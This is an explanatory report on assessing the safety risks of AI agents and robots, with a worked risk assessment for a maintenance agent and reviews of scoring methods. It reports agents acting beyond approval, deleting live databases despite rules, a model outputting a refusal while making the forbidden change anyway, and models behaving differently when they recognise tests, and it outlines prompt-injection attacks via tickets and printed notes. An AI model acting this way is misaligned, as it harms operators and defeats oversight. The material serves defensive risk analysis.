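A machine is in a safe state when it poses no unacceptable danger. For the warehouse arm, that usually means standing still. But if the arm has pinned a worker against the bench, an emergency stop may keep the worker trapped, and the safe action is to release the force.

A self-driving car that stops in a fast lane can cause a collision. Pulling over is safer, but it requires working sensors, steering and enough power to reach the roadside. The best choice also depends on how many cars make the same one. If a hundred robotaxis stop at traffic lights that have lost power, they can block an ambulance's route, whereas one would only be a nuisance. Fleet designers will miss this risk if they assess only one car at a time.

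In a chemical plant, switching everything off can be more dangerous than leaving it on. Suppose a reactor mixes two chemicals that release heat as they react. If an agent detects a problem and cuts all the power, the cooling pump stops but the reaction continues. The temperature and pressure rise, and the tank may burst. The safe response is to stop the supply of chemicals but keep the cooling and stirring on. Engineers therefore choose a safe position for each valve in advance. If the power fails, one spring closes the supply valve and another opens the cooling valve, with no software involved.

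*Safe-ROS* (2025) reports a similar limitation in a system that supervises robots independently. The researchers tested it in a nuclear inspection scenario, where it had to stop a robot that came too close to an obstacle. They note that stopping doesn't guarantee safety if the robot stops in a hazardous place.

### Harm without a malfunction

Car engineers use one standard for systems that malfunction and another for systems that work as designed but are still dangerous. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed brake sensor. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns harm that occurs without a malfunction. For example, a working camera may fail to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky.

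ISO 21448 calls the camera's weakness a functional insufficiency, and the bright sky that exposes it a triggering condition. It also covers misuse that designers could reasonably foresee, such as a driver who falls asleep because the car seems to drive itself. Engineers classify driving scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not. They reduce the known hazards by improving the design or restricting where the car may drive, and test widely to find the unknown ones. They release the car only when they judge the remaining risk acceptable, and keep watching for new hazards afterwards.

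This approach fits many AI failures better than a search for faults. In SayDo's buffer task, the arm, cameras and software all worked, and the robot did what the operator had asked. An engineer looking for a broken part would find none, even with chlorine gas in the laboratory. System-theoretic hazard analysis is similar in that it covers unsafe commands as well as broken parts.

ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles, so the retailer could use its method for the warehouse but couldn't claim to comply with it. The method is also harder to apply to a general-purpose agent. A lane-keeping system has one function, and its designers can describe the roads on which it should work, but no one can list every scenario to test for an agent that accepts any instruction in plain language. The retailer could make testing manageable by limiting the arm to handling clothes at one bench with a fixed set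 of movements.

### When security and safety conflict

Security measures usually block an action if they can't confirm that somebody has authorised it, which engineers call failing closed. This can be dangerous if the blocked action would have prevented an accident. Similarly, a door lock meant to stop burglars can trap people inside during a fire.

*AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a gate that rejects a robot's ordinary actions when a signature is invalid, a task has expired or the authorisation system has an error. To keep a network failure from making the robot dangerous, it proposes authorising a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force or returning to a marked safe position. An attacker could try to exploit this by triggering an emergency stop across a whole fleet. Each emergency action therefore needs its own conditions. For example, a car should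 stop in a fast lane only if it has no safer option.

Samarakoon and colleagues found that telling a model to ignore text in the scene, or masking that text, made attacks using printed notes much less successful, but they warn that these defences may impair tasks that require reading labels. For example, a robot that ignores all printed text could miss the word "bleach" on a bottle.

Remote connections cause a similar problem. Remote staff can help a stranded robotaxi only if the car accepts messages from outside, but an attacker might use the same connection. Closing it improves security but leaves the car without remote help. The draft Chinese standard would reduce this conflict by requiring the car to manage without the connection.

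### Principles for power plants and waterworks

Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical processes, such as those in power plants, factories and waterworks. On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from seven countries in all published guidance on using AI in these systems. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) sets out four principles:

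| Principle | What it asks operators to do |
|---|---|
| Understand AI | Learn how models fail, train staff, and preserve the skills needed to run the plant by hand |
| Consider AI use in the OT domain | Check whether established technology would do the job, protect plant data, and require suppliers to disclose the AI in their products |
| Establish governance and assurance | Assign responsibility, test away from live equipment first, and include AI in existing security checks |
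| Embed oversight and failsafes | Monitor the AI, keep people involved in critical decisions, and be able to return to conventional automation or manual control |

CISA and its partners write in the guidance that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because they may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. According to the guidance, simpler predictive models typically run near the machinery, for example to detect signs of wear, while language models typically run on business networks with data exported from the plant. CISA and its partners prefer systems that send data out of the plant without giving the AI a permanent route back in.

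They also want a person involved before AI takes active control of equipment, but that person may not have enough time to act. They warn in the guidance that problems can escalate before operators notice them. If a reactor can overheat in 20 seconds and an operator needs a minute to understand an alarm, only an automatic limit can prevent the accident. False alarms add to the problem by distracting operators.

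The principles are voluntary and leave much of the detail to each industry, which has its own safe states and procedures. The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly concern ordinary IT, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards required for critical infrastructure.

### Documented and projected injuries

The incidents and experiments above include no documented injury caused by an agent built on a language model. The smart-home researchers attacked their own accounts, and the robot tests used simulators, photographs or supervised laboratory arms. The Wuhan collisions caused actual harm, but they involved robotaxis, and police reported no injuries. Agents built on language models may still have hurt someone, because a report of a machine striking a worker may not include what kind of software controlled the machine.

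The projection that injuries will increase is based mainly on models getting better at controlling robots faster than they are learning to refuse dangerous tasks. In *Inspect Robots* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 33 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on four handling tasks, but on three of the four unsafe instructions, no model refused more than 5% of the time. Most of Grover's trials ended harmlessly only because the robot was clumsy, and a more skilful one would probably have completed more of them.

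The high failure rates in robot tests don't translate directly into injury rates, because several other things have to go wrong:

injuries per task = chance of a hazard × chance that the agent acts unsafely × chance that the safeguards fail × chance that someone is hurt

Suppose one warehouse task in 10,000 contains a hazard, the agent acts unsafely in half of those tasks, the safeguards then fail one time in ten, and one in five of those failures injures someone. That makes one injury per million tasks. If the hazard is a poisonous gas and the only safeguard is a speed cap, the safeguard always fails and the rate rises to one injury per 100,000 tasks. The robot tests measure only how often the agent acts unsafely when there is a hazard. The other three rates depend on the workplace, so the retailer would have to estimate them for its own warehouse.

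## How does risk assessment differ for autonomous systems?

A company can use the structure of classic risk assessment for an AI agent, but it has to change many of the inputs. Assessing the same agent twice shows which changes affect the result.

Suppose a furniture maker with 300 employees uses an agent to handle maintenance requests. Employees and suppliers email tickets to the agent, which reads and answers them. It can restart the company's cloud servers and delete unneeded storage volumes. It can also adjust the building's heating and ventilation, including the fans that clear solvent fumes from the varnishing workshop. It handles 12,000 tickets a year and saves $100,000 in labour. The company and its figures are invented.

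### The classic assessment

An assessor who works down the usual lists of threats treats the agent as one more piece of software and looks for intruders, defects and outages:

| Event | Loss per event | Events per year | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder steals the agent's password and copies company data | $300,000 | 0.05 | $15,000 |
| A software defect takes the agent offline for a day | $4,000 | 2 | $8,000 |
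| The cloud provider has an outage | $10,000 | 0.5 | $5,000 |
| An intruder tampers with the building controls | $40,000 | 0.05 | $2,000 |

The total is $30,000 a year, well below what the agent saves, so the company approves it. The assessor recommends changing the password more often because password theft is the largest item.

The risk assessment has no row for an agent that makes a mistake while it is online and nobody else has taken control of it. The assessor knew that the agent could delete storage volumes, but treated this permission as part of its job description rather than as a risk. The $40,000 figure for tampering includes the possibility of an injury without listing it separately.

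### Assessing each action

The second assessment starts with a list of everything the agent's credentials let it do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. Each action gets its own row, because a single row for "the agent" would group a badly worded reply with a deleted database. The company can then see which permission creates the most risk and consider removing it.

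The assessor then asks what would happen if the agent took each action at the wrong time, whatever the reason. The model might misread a ticket, or a stranger might hide an instruction in one. The agencies describe an agent that installs security updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete logs even when the request comes from someone outside the IT group. The insider doesn't need a stolen password, so an assessor who looked only for stolen passwords would miss this risk.

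Mistakes need as much attention as attacks, because most of the real-world harm in the ROGUE-AI collection happened without an attacker.

### From events per year to a rate per run

The classic table gives events per year, which works for outages because the company can count past ones. The number of mistakes an agent makes depends on how much work it does, so the assessor needs the chance of a mistake per run and the number of runs. These combine in the same way as the failure rate and number of patches did. With a 0.1% chance of harm per run and 1,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one harmful run is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%. The table applies the same 0.1% to each of the agent's actions, so they differ only in the number of runs and the size of the loss.

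| Action | Runs per year | Expected mistakes | Chance of at least one | Loss per mistake | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a ticket | 12,000 | 12 | Over 99.9% | $200 | $2,400 |
| Restart a server | 4,000 | 4 | 98% | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Delete a storage volume | 200 | 0.2 | 18% | $150,000 | $30,000 |
| Change the workshop's ventilation | 1,000 | 1 | 63% | Assessed separately | Assessed separately |

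Mistakes add $36,400 to the yearly loss, and most of that comes from the action the agent takes least often.

Attacks through tickets need their own estimate, because an attacker who finds wording that works can use it again. Suppose the company expects one malicious ticket a year to get past its filters, with a 5% chance of making the agent delete a live volume. That adds $7,500 and brings the total to $73,900 a year, more than twice the original $30,000.

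In practice, the chance of harm differs from ticket to ticket. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the chance that at least one run causes harm, which multiplies together the chances that each run goes well and subtracts the product from one. The paper also found that much of the risk often comes from the few inputs most likely to cause a failure.

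Suppose that of 1,000 tickets, 990 are safe and ten each have a 10% chance of causing harm, perhaps because a test volume and a live one have similar names. The average chance of harm per ticket is still 0.1%, and the chance of at least one harmful run is 65%. If the company can recognise those ten tickets and give them to a person, it removes all the risk that comes from the agent. But they are difficult to find, because a random sample of 100 tickets would show no harm about 90% of the time.

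Jones and colleagues estimate such risks from small tests. They run each input many times to measure how often it produces the bad behaviour, then extrapolate from the highest rates to a much larger number of inputs. When they used 900 inputs to predict the risk across 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to help decide whether a problem is likely to appear at all, but less useful for a budget, because a tenfold error could turn 0.2 wrong deletions a year into 0.02 or 2.

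### When many runs fail together

The 63% figure depends on the runs being independent. If a new version of the model misreads the label that marks a volume as in use, every copy of the agent will misread it on every run.

An average of 0.2 wrong deletions a year could mean one deletion every five years, or 40 deletions in one weekend once every 200 years. The expected loss is $30,000 a year in both cases, but the weekend would cost $6 million, which might bankrupt the company. Dependence between runs lowers the chance of any loss in a given year from 18% to 0.5%, but makes any loss much larger. The assessor therefore has to record the worst plausible single loss as well as the average. The company can reduce that worst loss by setting the cloud account to block more than three deletions a day.

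Shared failures also make checks less effective. Suppose a second copy of the model reviews every deletion. If its errors were independent of the first copy's, it would catch 90% of the mistakes and reduce the rate of harmful deletions from 0.1% to 0.01%. But if half of the mistakes come from a misreading that both copies share, the reviewer misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, so the rate falls only to 0.055%.

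### Adding reversibility to impact

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Traditional risk assessment can include recovery costs in the impact, but an assessor who just rates a deletion as "high" won't see how much an undo function would help.

Suppose the company's cloud account keeps deleted volumes for seven days, and the agent's credential can't shorten that period. Restoring a volume costs $5,000 in lost work, and staff notice 95% of wrong deletions in time. The expected loss per wrong deletion is then:

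0.95 × $5,000 + 0.05 × $150,000 = $12,250

This figure replaces the $150,000 for both mistakes and attacks, and the total yearly loss falls from $73,900 to about $39,500, even though the agent is as likely to make a mistake as before. The result depends heavily on how quickly people notice wrong deletions. If they noticed only half of them within a week, the expected loss would be $77,500 per wrong deletion.

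An action can have permanent effects even when the software can undo it. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) distinguishes damage that the tools can't undo, such as a sent message, from actions that needed prior approval. If the agent changes a live server before the responsible committee approves the change, an engineer can restore the old setting, but the agent has still acted without permission, and anything that happened before the setting was restored remains. The furniture maker's table should therefore mark which actions need approval as well as which ones the software can reverse.

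The assessor should also count how many things an action affects. Khurdi's scoring system rates the reassignment of a customer's case as low severity because it is easy to reverse. In one run, an agent reassigned 189 cases unrelated to its task, and the run still scored "low".

### A separate limit for injuries

The agent changes the workshop's ventilation 1,000 times a year, so a 0.1% error rate means one wrong setting a year. If one wrong setting in 20 injures somebody by exposing them to dangerous fumes, the company should expect one injury every 20 years.

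If the assessor priced an injury at $200,000, one injury every 20 years would average out to a loss of $10,000 a year. In the table, that would look like a smaller problem than deleted storage, and the agent's labour savings would more than cover it. A company that adds everything up in dollars could therefore approve the agent without deciding whether that injury rate is acceptable.

In the second assessment, the company instead sets a limit on risk that applies regardless of any savings. Suppose it accepts at most one such injury in 10,000 years. If the company relied on the agent's accuracy alone, the agent could make at most one wrong change in 500,000, and showing this would take about 1.5 million tests without a failure. The limit is easier to meet with a separate controller that keeps the fans above a minimum speed while anyone is in the workshop. If the controller fails once in 1,000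 times, independently of the agent, the expected rate is one injury in 20,000 years. The agent must not be able to change the controller's settings.

Safety engineers already set targets for how rare catastrophic failures should be. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The paper leaves safety out of its overall average score for agents, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time could cause a catastrophe in the other 1%. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) also includes a rule to keep high risks from being averaged out.

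### When the assessment stops being valid

An agent's risks can change faster than a yearly review would catch, so the company should tie reassessment to particular events.

Every error rate in the assessment has to be checked again when the model changes, because the old rates may no longer apply. If the new model made mistakes in 0.3% of deletions, the original estimate of $30,000 a year would rise to $90,000.

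A new tool brings its own risks and may also change the risks of the tools an agent already has. Suppose a company's agent can read internal tickets, and the company then lets it post notices on the public website. The agent could now publish those tickets. The assessor therefore has to check the new tool both on its own and in combination with the others. Five tools make ten possible pairs, and a sixth adds five more.

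A new permission can be easy to miss because the software doesn't change. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a company that checks a purchasing agent's permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Over time, other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. An attacker who takes over a minor tool can then use the purchasing agent's access to alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate.

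Risk also depends on the agent's workload and supervision. If the number of tickets doubles, the expected number of mistakes doubles. If the company stops having an employee approve deletions, mistakes that the employee would have caught take effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant, but could be unacceptable when nobody checks its work.

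The company doesn't have to repeat the whole assessment after every change. It can record the model version, tools and permissions that the assessment covered, and if one of these changes, software can suspend the affected actions. After a change to the ventilation tool, the company would reassess the ventilation row and the combinations that include it, while the agent continues to answer tickets.

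### What a successful test proves

A company would normally estimate the 0.1% in the example by testing the agent before deployment. But one successful test of an agent is much weaker evidence than one successful test of a conventional program, which will usually do the same thing again given the same input.

Khurdi ran nine models on simulated customer service and IT maintenance tasks, with 2,128 runs in total. After each run, a program compared the database with its original state to see whether the agent had done damage. In one task, the agent was supposed to stop because a change needed a committee's approval, but at least one model from each of the six families tested did damage. No model did damage on every run of any task, and the highest rate was 12 out of 16 runs.

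A single test would therefore often have missed the damage. Among 13 combinations of model and task that sometimes caused damage, one test would on average have found none 80% of the time. For five combinations with models that Khurdi hadn't used while designing the tasks, the figure was 57.5%, though Khurdi considers that sample too small to confirm the result. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in 5 of 32 runs of the approval task, so a single test would have missed it 84% of the time. An assessor would need about 18 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

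Khurdi chose tasks that were likely to cause damage some of the time, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary maintenance work. The data don't fully support Khurdi's conclusion that tests before deployment can't certify an agent. The experiment shows that one test per task isn't enough, but repeated tests can still find failures that happen often, and the 18 runs would cost little.

Rare failures are the main difficulty because detecting them takes many tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many tests are needed for a model with a given failure rate to have less than a 5% chance of passing them all. This takes 299 tests for a failure rate of 1% and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%. The furniture maker's agent deletes only 200 volumes a year, so 2,995 deletions would take about 15 years of normal work. The company would have to run most of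 its tests on a copy of its systems.

Even a large number of tests may contain less information than it appears to. If the company writes 120 tickets and rewords each one 25 times, it has 3,000 tests, but the agent will tend to respond similarly to different versions of the same ticket. Kaur uses a standard correction:

effective number of tests = *n* ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*]

Here *n* is the number of tests, *m* is the number of versions of each ticket and *ρ* measures how similar the results are across versions of the same ticket. With a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the 3,000 tests give about as much information as 880 independent ones. The tickets must also resemble real ones, because a perfect score sets no upper limit on the real failure rate if dangerous tickets are common in practice but missing from the test.

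Developers' published results are often hard to use. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares several, including an OpenAI figure that counts repeated attempts at a single task and an Anthropic figure that counts tasks with up to 30 attempts each. A reported failure rate of 0% means little without the number of trials, what counted as a trial and how the developer rounded.

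Comparing two models is harder still. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), 2,000 runs per model typically produced no failure. This gives an upper limit on the failure rate but not the rate itself, so the researchers couldn't tell whether additional training had made failures rarer. They propose making the failure artificially more common, measuring how often it then occurs, and estimating the original rate from the result. This requires changing how the model computes its output, which customers of a commercial model usually can't do.

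A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations. Suppose a model recognises half of the company's tests and makes no mistakes in those. Then 2,995 successful tests provide only as much evidence as about 1,500 unrecognised ones, and the highest failure rate consistent with them doubles to about 0.2%. If the model recognises every test, running more won't help. Testing on realistic copies of the company's systems makes recognition harder, but the company can't be sure that the model hasn't recognised the tests.

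An agent's results can vary between runs even when developers reduce the randomness in the model's output. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task, reducing this randomness wherever the provider allowed it. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on some runs, and many models were sensitive to how the instruction was worded.

The company's choice of what to measure in a test matters as much as how often it repeats the test. In 12 of 16 runs of the approval task, Llama 3.3 70B output a refusal but made the change anyway. An assessor who read only the transcripts would have counted these runs as safe refusals. For the three models outside the design process, the test environment's own checks also scored 18 of 20 damaging runs of this task as successes, because they covered only the two database fields that the task mentioned.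 The furniture maker should therefore compare its servers and building controls before and after each test, including parts that the agent had no reason to touch.

Because tests can't rule out rare failures, Khurdi recommends checking every irreversible action just before it takes effect. For the maintenance agent, that could mean a program that blocks the deletion of any volume a server has used in the past month. This check works even if the company has misjudged the error rate, as long as the program's record of which volumes are in use is correct.

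### Do agents need a new framework?

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to manage agents' risks within existing cybersecurity frameworks, so that proven principles, such as least privilege and layered defences, apply consistently across all their systems. They first published this joint guidance in May 2026, and it is still current. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security last updated its edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), in September.

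The same agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This is consistent with their position that a risk framework can handle agents, because avoiding an activity is one of the standard ways to treat a risk, and it is reasonable when nobody can estimate the risk well. The agencies say that organisations should expect agents to behave unpredictably until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature.

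They also agree with their critics that rules made for people don't always work for autonomous agents, and that analysing a system one component at a time is not enough, because many of the risks come from how the components interact.

Critics argue that existing frameworks miss the parts of an agent that determine its risk. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compare eleven legal and policy documents on AI, including NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, which is separate from its classic guide. They point out that an older model with write access to a database can change it, while an advanced model that only writes text can't act on anything. Rules based on how advanced a model is therefore miss permissions, isolation and the code that runs the agent. They also argue that testing and validation, which NIST relies on, don't work when an agent chooses different steps each time.

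Osmond and Jego are right about permissions, as the furniture maker's second table shows. Their objection to testing is too broad, because Khurdi ran each task many times and checked the final state to measure failure rates for agents whose steps varied. An agent's tools limit what it can do, but its system prompt doesn't, although Osmond and Jego describe its purpose as "strictly bound by the system prompt and the specific API tools" it can use. Agents deleted live databases belonging to PocketOS and Replit's customer despite written rules.

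Other critics identify narrower gaps. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) finds that the US Department of Defense's guide to AI cybersecurity risk assumes that administrators set access rules explicitly, whereas agents may in effect grant one another access through their messages. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) notes that international standards specify what organisations should govern, but not where software should check an approval limit or how it should block an unsafe action. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) reports that most of the frameworks it compares contain little on the risks of agents.

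The maintenance agent offers a way to test both positions:

| Part of the classic assessment | Result for the maintenance agent | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Set the scope, name an owner and decide how much risk to accept | Survives | The company still has to make these decisions |
| List threats | Needs new inputs | The usual lists leave out wrong choices by a working agent |
| Find weaknesses | Needs new inputs | The assessor has to list every permitted action and dangerous combinations of tools |
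| Estimate likelihood | Needs new inputs | Mistakes depend on the rate per run and the number of runs |
| Estimate impact | Needs new inputs | The loss depends on whether anyone can undo the action in time, and on how many things it affects |
| Multiply likelihood by loss | Survives for money | The calculation is the same, but the company also needs the worst single loss |
| Add all harm into one total | Fails | Savings could offset injuries |
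| Assume that a component will keep behaving as it did in its test | Fails | Behaviour varies between runs and may change during tests |
| Review the assessment regularly | Needs new inputs | Changes to the model, tools or permissions have to trigger a review |

The agencies are right that the classic structure can accommodate an agent. An assessor could have entered the 12 wrong replies a year on NIST's existing scale for accidents, where they would count as "high". But nothing in the usual lists would have prompted the assessor to do so, and the first assessment missed the injury risk and produced a result less than half that of the second. The critics' case is therefore stronger against the lists and evidence that assessors rely on than against the method itself.

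In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. This voluntary guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to companies that use them. It builds on NIST's existing cybersecurity framework but adds a new category, the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that violate its operator's rules or controls. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, and the harm from a control incident may have nothing to do with information. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised use of machinery.

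If the furniture maker's agent shut down the fans against company rules and without instruction, that could be a control incident. If a supplier's email tricked the agent into doing it, NIST, NSA and CISA would not treat it as primarily a control incident, because the instruction came from an adversary. The people in the workshop would breathe the same fumes either way, so the company needs to plan for both kinds of incident.

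The joint guidance would probably rule out the agent in its present form, since managing live servers and workshop ventilation are not low-risk tasks. A company that follows the guidance strictly would let the agent answer routine tickets and suggest other changes for employees to make. A company willing to take more risk could use the second assessment to decide which permissions to add. It might let the agent restart servers, which does little harm when it goes wrong, and have an employee approve the 200 deletions a year, about four a week. It should not let the agent control the fans until the separate controller is working.

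## Which assessment methods exist, and how well do they work?

The furniture maker built its second assessment from scratch, one permission at a time. Published methods could have saved it some of that work. Depending on the method, the assessor gets a list of threats to check, a score or risk tier, a set of test results, or an analysis of how a system could cause harm. Before relying on a method, a company should know whether two assessors using it would get the same answer, whether its answers have matched later incidents, and which harms it leaves out. The methods' developers offer little evidence that assessors agree, and even less that the answers match later incidents.

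### Threat lists

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security checklists, has a Top 10 list of risks for AI agents, dated 2026. An assessor can turn each entry into a question about a particular agent, such as the one that answers the retailer's customers:

| Entry | Question for the retailer |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Could a customer's message change what the agent is trying to do? |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | Could the agent pay a refund to the wrong person? |
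| Identity and privilege abuse | Does its credential allow more than lookups and refunds? |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Who wrote the tools it loads? |
| Unexpected code execution | Could text that it reads end up running as a program? |
| Memory and context poisoning | Could a false note from one conversation affect the next? |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Does it trust messages from other agents? |
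| Cascading failures | Would its mistake spread to the ordering agent? |
| Human–agent trust exploitation | Would an employee approve anything it proposes? |
| Rogue agents | Would anyone notice if it acted outside its task? |

Two assessors may well file the same incident under different entries. The PocketOS deletion could count as tool misuse, because the agent deleted the wrong volume, or as privilege abuse, because it used a token meant for managing domains. This matters little for a checklist, which is meant to keep assessors from forgetting something, but it would distort a count of incidents by category.

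The Top 10 is largely based on a longer OWASP document that describes ten "core" risks, including unsafe interaction with critical systems such as waterworks. When OWASP matches the two lists, it includes that risk only as an overlap, never as the main counterpart of a Top 10 entry. An assessor who uses only the Top 10 could therefore overlook physical harm.

MITRE ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, is a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques, with case studies of attacks on AI systems. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one stage, and a technique is a way of achieving it. An assessor can use ATLAS to trace an attack such as EchoLeak from the first email to the stolen data and look for a defence at each stage. ATLAS would be much less useful for assessing the leak of screenshots that coding agents published on GitHub, because no attacker was involved.

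### OWASP's score

Security teams usually rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). OWASP's AI vulnerability scoring system, AIVSS, starts from the CVSS score and adds to it according to what the agent can do. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current version in March, and the security company Spektion still described it as early-stage in the middle of the year. The calculation has two steps:

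uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

To get the factor sum, the assessor scores each of ten traits as 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds up the scores. The traits are autonomy, powerful tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identity, work with other agents, and the ability to modify itself. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has shown how to, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

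In one of OWASP's examples, malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false data to an agent that runs a city's water treatment. The agent shuts off the water supply and starts a decontamination. The flaw has a CVSS score of 6.9, which is medium, and the agent's traits add up to 7.5:

uplift = 3.1 × 0.75 × 0.97 ≈ 2.26

AIVSS = (6.9 + 2.26) × 1 ≈ 9.2

A score of 9.0 or more is critical, so the agent's traits raise the flaw by two severity levels.

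A second assessor could follow the same instructions and get a lower score. OWASP gives the agent a full point for working with other agents because it coordinates with "downstream physical infrastructure systems". But the scoring guide reserves a full point for complex coordination among agents, and these systems are pumps, not agents. OWASP also gives a full point for self-modification because the agent overrides its safety configuration, but the guide gives half a point to an agent that can change only its own prompts or configuration. With half a point for each, the score drops to 8.9, which is high rather than critical.

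Safeguards cause a larger disagreement. Suppose the waterworks has an engineer approve every action. If the assessor records this by setting autonomy to 0, the score falls only to 8.9 and the risk stays high, because autonomy is one of ten equally weighted traits. Recording it as a strong mitigation instead gives 6.1, and doing both gives 5.9, which are both medium.

The formula also makes different flaws look alike. For an agent with the same traits and no safeguards, it simplifies to:

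AIVSS ≈ 7.3 + 0.27 × CVSS

Even a trivial flaw would score at least 7.3 (high), and a four-point difference in CVSS would shrink to about one point. This reduces disagreements about the CVSS score, such as the one over EchoLeak, but also real differences in severity. OWASP responds that when the traits account for most of the score, the company should restrict the agent rather than just patch the flaw. That is sensible, but an assessor could reach the same conclusion by reading the list of traits, without calculating anything.

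In December 2025, OWASP asked its contributors how severe they thought each risk was, and it calls the result an "external validation signal". The survey is weak evidence that the scores predict harm, because it collected opinions from people who had helped with the project. Respondents ranked access control first, closely followed by critical systems and goal manipulation. Goal manipulation has the lowest score (7.1) among OWASP's ten scored examples, although that example describes a mild case.

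The average ratings for the ten risks differed by at most 31% of the scale. OWASP interprets this as a sign that the risks are closely connected, but averages also end up close together when respondents disagree and their ratings cancel out.

The lower limit of 0.67 for strong safeguards is also a judgement. OWASP calls the limit provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their safeguards work.

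### AURA and ARC

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, propose a score that an agent can calculate for itself before it acts. A language model identifies the circumstances of a planned action and rates its risk from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, such as privacy and reversibility. AURA then takes a weighted average. If each dimension has only one set of circumstances, the formula is:

γ = 100 × (sum of weight × rating) ÷ (sum of weights)

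Under the sample thresholds, the agent may go ahead on its own at a score below 30, needs safeguards from 30 to 60, and must ask a person at a score of 60 or above. In the paper's example, an agent about to fill in a sign-up form on an untrusted website scores 58, so it must first confirm the user's email address and identity. The three highest ratings are 0.80 for consent, 0.72 for autonomy and 0.55 for reversibility.

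That result depends on the weights. If the example's five dimensions have equal weights, the other two ratings must add up to about 0.83. Doubling the weight of consent would then raise the score to 62, and the agent would have to ask a person. Two companies that weighted consent this differently would get different decisions from the same ratings.

Averaging can also hide a serious danger. Suppose an action is rated 1.0 for physical harm and 0.1 on four other dimensions. With equal weights it scores 28, so the sample thresholds would let the agent go ahead. AURA has a second score for how concentrated the risk is, which a company using only the sample thresholds would miss. Here it would be 72 out of 100, and Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend reviewing the outliers in such cases.

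AURA also stores past ratings and reuses them for similar actions. This makes its answers more consistent, but can repeat an early mistake. Satta Chiris and Mishra acknowledge that language models may respond differently to statements with the same meaning. They don't report testing whether different models or people would give the same ratings, or comparing scores with later harm.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* avoids the averaging problem by basing the risk tier on the worst rating. The assessor scores twelve dimensions from 1 to 3, including the agent's authority to act, the sensitivity of its data and whether its actions are reversible. A single 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier, and so does full autonomy. Of the remaining agents, those that score 1 on every dimension are low-risk and the rest are medium-risk. The rule also includes a threshold of 1.5 for the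 average score, but this never changes the tier, because the average can't reach 1.5 unless at least one dimension scores 2, which already rules out the low-risk tier.

In ARC's example of the rule, a typical system that supports people's decisions has scores that add up to 17, an average of 1.42. It is still high-risk because it works with regulated data and gets a 3 for data sensitivity. None of ARC's seven sample profiles is low-risk. Even a tool that only suggests code is medium-risk, partly because it remembers the current session. A company whose agents all end up in the top two tiers will learn little from these ratings about which to deal with first.

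The developers admit that scoring is subjective, and one of their own profiles shows that this can change an agent's risk rating. The profile describes agents that make purchases and payments but gives them a 1 for authority to act, which the guide defines as read-only or advisory. The guide assigns a 3 to agents with full authority to carry out transactions, so an assessor who followed it literally would rate these agents high-risk, whereas the profile rates them medium-risk. The developers report no test of whether assessors agree.

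### Testing a running agent

Automated probing replaces some of these judgements with measurements. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) tested a research assistant made by the chip company NVIDIA, where several of them work. The assistant searches the web and a collection of documents, summarises what it finds, refines the summary and writes a report.

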